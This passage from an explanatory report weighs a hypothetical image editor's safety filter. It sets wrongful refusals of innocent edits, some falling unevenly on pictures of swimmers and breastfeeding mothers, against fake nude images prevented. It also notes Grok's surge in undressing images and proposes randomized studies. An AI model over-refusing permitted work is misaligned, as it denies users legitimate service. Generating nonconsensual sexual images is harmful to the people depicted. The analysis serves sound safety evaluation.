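Every safeguard blocks some innocent requests, and the number can be large because innocent requests are so common. Suppose Pellam's new filter wrongly refuses 0.5% of legitimate edits. With 2 million edits a day, that is about 10,000 refusals. Whether this is a reasonable price depends on how much abuse there is to prevent:

| Abusive attempts a day | Abusive images prevented | Wrongly refused edits | Wrongly refused edits per image prevented |
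|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 10,000 | about 280 |
| 20,000 | 720 | 10,000 | about 14 |

Most people would probably accept 280 wrongly refused edits of holiday photos to spare one person a fake nude picture, but they might not accept the same ratio for a filter against mildly insulting captions. The refusals may also fall unevenly, because a filter that reacts to bare skin will refuse pictures of swimmers and breastfeeding mothers more often than pictures of people in winter coats. Pellam should therefore report wrongful refusals by type of picture, alongside the images it prevented.

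Refusals can also weaken the safeguard over time. If customers complain about them far more often than victims complain about harm, managers will feel steady pressure to loosen the filter. Testing also takes money for specialists and time before launch, and a company that spends most of its testing budget on one spectacular risk may neglect a common one.

### Where refused users go

Some people whose requests Pellam refuses will get the image from another program. If 30% of the 720 images that the repair prevents each day are made elsewhere, the net reduction is 504 images a day. Pellam's logs don't distinguish users who give up from users who move to another app, so the true percentage can't be calculated from them.

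There are good reasons to expect some displacement. According to the IWF, offenders once had to combine several tools to produce abuse images, but single applications can now do it with little effort and no technical skill. NCMEC is tracking cases across the United States in which people, often classmates, used "nudify" apps to make and spread pictures. The UK AI Security Institute reports that freely available models trail the best proprietary ones by four to eight months. That estimate covers general ability, but if image editing follows the same pattern, a feature that Pellam withholds will soon be available elsewhere without Pellam's safeguards.

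The surge on X suggests, however, that displacement is far from complete. Undressing apps were already widely available, yet Grok's output rose about fourteenfold once users discovered how easy it was to make such pictures and saw others doing it. Many of them had apparently not cared enough to look for a special app, so making the pictures harder to produce should deter some of them. Nobody seems to have counted what the undressing apps produced in the same weeks, so part of the surge could have been people moving to X from elsewhere.

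A safeguard that only delays abuse can also be worthwhile. The institute uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when defenders see a dangerous ability coming and when malicious people can easily use it. This time helps only if people use it to prepare. For example, schools could write rules about faked pictures, and police could learn to investigate them.

### Studies that could give an answer

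Pellam could measure the effect of its next filter by staggering the release. It could divide its market into 40 regions with similar traffic and randomly choose 20 to get the filter in the first week, with the other 20 getting it in the fifth. For four weeks, the company could compare two groups of regions that differ only by chance, apart from the filter. Growth in use, whether from a popular post about the editor or a school holiday, should affect both groups alike and so not distort the comparison.

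With 40 abusive images a day across all regions, the regions without the filter would produce about 560 in four weeks. If the filter stops 90% of them, the other regions would produce about 56, a gap that chance could hardly explain. If it stops only 10%, they would produce about 504, a difference that chance alone could produce. Randomly assigning the filter by region is better than by account, because a harasser with two accounts could otherwise be in both groups.

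The result would be more credible if outsiders had access to the data. They should choose which edits to examine, label the pictures without knowing which region they came from, and publish the plan before they see the results. They should count abusive images, wrongful refusals and complaints per user as well as per attempt, since refusals can provoke extra attempts. Pellam would need a lawful and private way to show them the pictures, and child abuse images would have to go to the authorities instead.

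Leaving half the regions without the new filter for a month may seem wrong, and if Pellam already has good evidence that the filter works, it should switch it on everywhere. If engineers have to introduce it gradually, drawing lots for the order adds no further delay. Pellam could also run both the old and new filters everywhere, block a picture if either flags it, and record which one did. Nobody would lose protection, and the records would show which pictures the old filter would have let through, but not how abusers would have behaved if it had been the only filter.

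None of this tests whether red teaming itself reduces harm. To test that, a large developer could randomly choose which planned features get two extra weeks of red teaming before launch, then compare confirmed complaints about the two groups over the three months after launch. A developer with as many products as Microsoft could assemble a reasonable sample over a few years. But the features would differ widely, and serious complaints might be too rare to compare, so the study might need several companies.

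Canada's scoring system offers a similar opportunity to study impact assessments. Level I systems are exempt from the peer review required at higher levels, so researchers could compare systems scoring just below the Level II threshold with those just above it. If the two groups are otherwise alike, a later difference in overturned decisions or complaints would probably come from the stricter duties. The comparison fails if departments adjust their answers to stay below the threshold, which researchers could check for by looking for an unusually large number of scores just under it. There may also be too few systems near the threshold to compare.

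Researchers lack a count of harm to people that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report. Singh and colleagues want the debate about AI safety to centre on people's everyday experiences of harm, and a regular survey could collect those experiences. Suppose 1% of adults learn each year that somebody has made a fake sexual picture of them. To have a good chance of detecting a fall to 0.5%, researchers would have to question about 4,700 people each time, more than twice as many as the 2,028 in the UK AI Security Institute's survey on emotional use of AI. They would also have to ask the same question every year, even as the technology changed. The survey would still miss people who don't know that such a picture of them exists.
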